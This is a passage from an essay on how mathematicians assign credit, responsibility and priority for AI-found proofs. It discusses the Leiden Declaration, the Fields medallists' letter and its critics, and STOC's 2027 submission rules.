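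Its drafters argue that models are trained on published mathematics and often fail to cite it, so a result that seems to come from a machine draws on the uncredited work of many people. They ask authors to disclose which tools they used, to actively look for the sources of a model's ideas, and to say so in the paper when they cannot find them. Authors who use AI remain solely responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work completely.

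In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers says he took part in the conference but did not sign the declaration. In a passage quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, he imagines an AI that finds problems in the literature, solves them, and puts its solutions into a proof assistant. He argues that there would then be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, refuses to sign for the same reason. Both consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit-distance counterexample.

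Michael Harris of Columbia University, who writes the blog Silicon Reckoner and helped to draft the declaration, replies that authorship is a social convention and that the community will settle it politically. His best evidence comes from particle physics, where two experiments had authorship rules that didn't depend on who had the ideas. In 1988 a detector team at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on every physics paper and its engineers on the first. In 1994 another experiment, at Fermilab near Chicago, required twelve hours of work a week for authorship.

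Harris is right that mathematicians can choose whose names go on their papers, but that choice does not change who had the idea. The declaration treats credit and responsibility as a pair, but they often belong to different people, because people can later agree to take responsibility for an idea that someone else had. When Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920, he left notebooks full of formulas, most without proofs. Bruce Berndt and others later spent decades proving them. They are responsible for correcting any mistakes in those proofs, but the formulas are still Ramanujan's.

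Harris also compares AI to the tank that leaked poisonous gas at Bhopal in 1984, since no court thought of blaming the tank. This is a good argument for holding a person or a company responsible for a model's proof, but it has no bearing on credit, because the tank had done nothing that anyone might praise.

Gowers is more convincing about credit than about responsibility. Even in the future he imagines, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim and that the paper cites the right earlier work. The unit-distance paper left out closely related work, and a Lean check would not have caught that.

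OpenAI sides with Gowers on credit. When it published its ten results in the summer, it wrote that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* notes that this statement came out on the same day as Harris's defence of human authorship. OpenAI benefits commercially when its models appear as authors, but its argument about honesty does not depend on who makes it. The paper on problem 1196 offers a workable compromise by listing only people as authors and stating plainly in the text that a model found the proof. This follows the declaration's advice on disclosure but not its ban on giving credit to machines.

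### Priority and the Fields medallists' letter

Mathematicians traditionally credit a theorem to whoever proves it first, which rewards speed. Anyone who hurried used to run a serious risk of publishing a wrong proof. Lean removes much of that risk, so a company can now safely announce a theorem before anybody has explained the proof or traced its sources.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They included Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, James Maynard and Tao (2026), who also posted the letter on his blog. The signatories argue that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned" because companies solve famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians solve them as a means to understanding.

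The letter's signatories complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, "leaving no time for a proper writeup", for isolating the new methods or for citing earlier work. They think this raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism. They also write that "AI-conceived ideas" would never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians developed them. With that wording, the signatories, who include Tao, concede more than he and the other signatories of the Leiden Declaration did, since it allows that a machine can have the idea.

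The letter does not propose any rules, such as a waiting period before an announcement. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that mathematicians also founded an Association for Human Mathematics that week, and that Tao now felt conflicted about a promotional video for OpenAI in which he had appeared a few months earlier.

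The replies came quickly, and several were critical.

- Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered that taking differences of the cubes three times always gives 6, which later helped him to understand polynomials. But some mathematicians, including Gowers, care about understanding mainly because it helps them to solve problems, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.
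- Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, thinks the criticism also applies to mathematicians. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that the profession nurtures its students and ideas with the care the letter describes. He also finds it ironic that the signatories released their own letter in a hurry.
- Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the letter to age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he compares famous problems to the old problem of finding longitude at sea, which once attracted prizes and great talent and which satellites now solve for anyone. If compute can solve a celebrated problem, he argues, we have learned that it did not need exceptional human ingenuity.
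- András Juhász, writing a month later for Proofs and Prompts, wants to separate competition from attribution. Mathematicians scoop each other more often than they admit, sometimes by forgetting a conversation and then "rediscovering" its contents, so OpenAI's decision to enter a race was nothing new. Failing to credit people would still be wrong.

Juhász's distinction makes the medallists' complaint easier to act on. Nobody can stop a company from trying a famous problem, but a journal or prize committee can refuse to recognize a result until its authors have cited prior work. Haste would then matter less, because a rushed announcement would establish only a date. Nguyen's argument is weaker, because the medallists objected that the solutions arrive without the ideas in usable form. They did not defend the prestige of solving hard problems.

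OpenAI published its 722 papers less than four weeks after the letter, so the letter did not slow it down. But on 26 October, OpenAI wrote that its release process was evolving in response to academics' feedback, and it followed outside experts' advice to release each of its three new results in a different way.

### Judging people

In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but observes that departments count papers and judge young researchers by their publication lists. It would be strange, he writes, to spend decades rewarding output "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". He thinks the medallists missed a chance to change those rewards.

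STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, but despite the limit, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

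Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring committees. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off date implies that older papers are better evidence than newer ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before AI a strong candidate had a 50% chance of writing an impressive paper in a given year and a weak one had a 1% chance. Such a paper would then have multiplied the odds that its author was strong by 50. If AI raises the two chances to 80% and 40%, the same paper only doubles the odds. The paper may be just as good, but it is much weaker evidence of its author's ability, so committees have to look for evidence that a model could not have produced.

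A video only partly tests whether an author understands the work, because a model can write the script. Live questions are harder to prepare for and probably work better, but a conference with 1,665 submissions could not easily question every author live. Both tests also favour people who explain well.

These rules reward something outside the three meanings of credit, which were causing a result, having its idea and answering for its correctness.

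| Rule or practice | What it mainly rewards |
| --- | --- |
| Priority by date | Causing a proof to exist before anyone else does |
| Clay prize | Having the idea, possibly including earlier ideas, once mathematicians accept the proof |
| Leiden Declaration | Answering for the proof and its citations |
| OpenAI's statement on attribution | Having the idea, whether a person or a model had it |
| STOC's video and the hiring proposal | Understanding the proof, whoever found it |

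A student who got a theorem from a single prompt and then spent six months mastering the proof would do well at STOC, although none of the ideas were hers. Alpöge found the starting point for the Riemann proof and chose much of its direction, but would have trouble making a video about the theta lifts.
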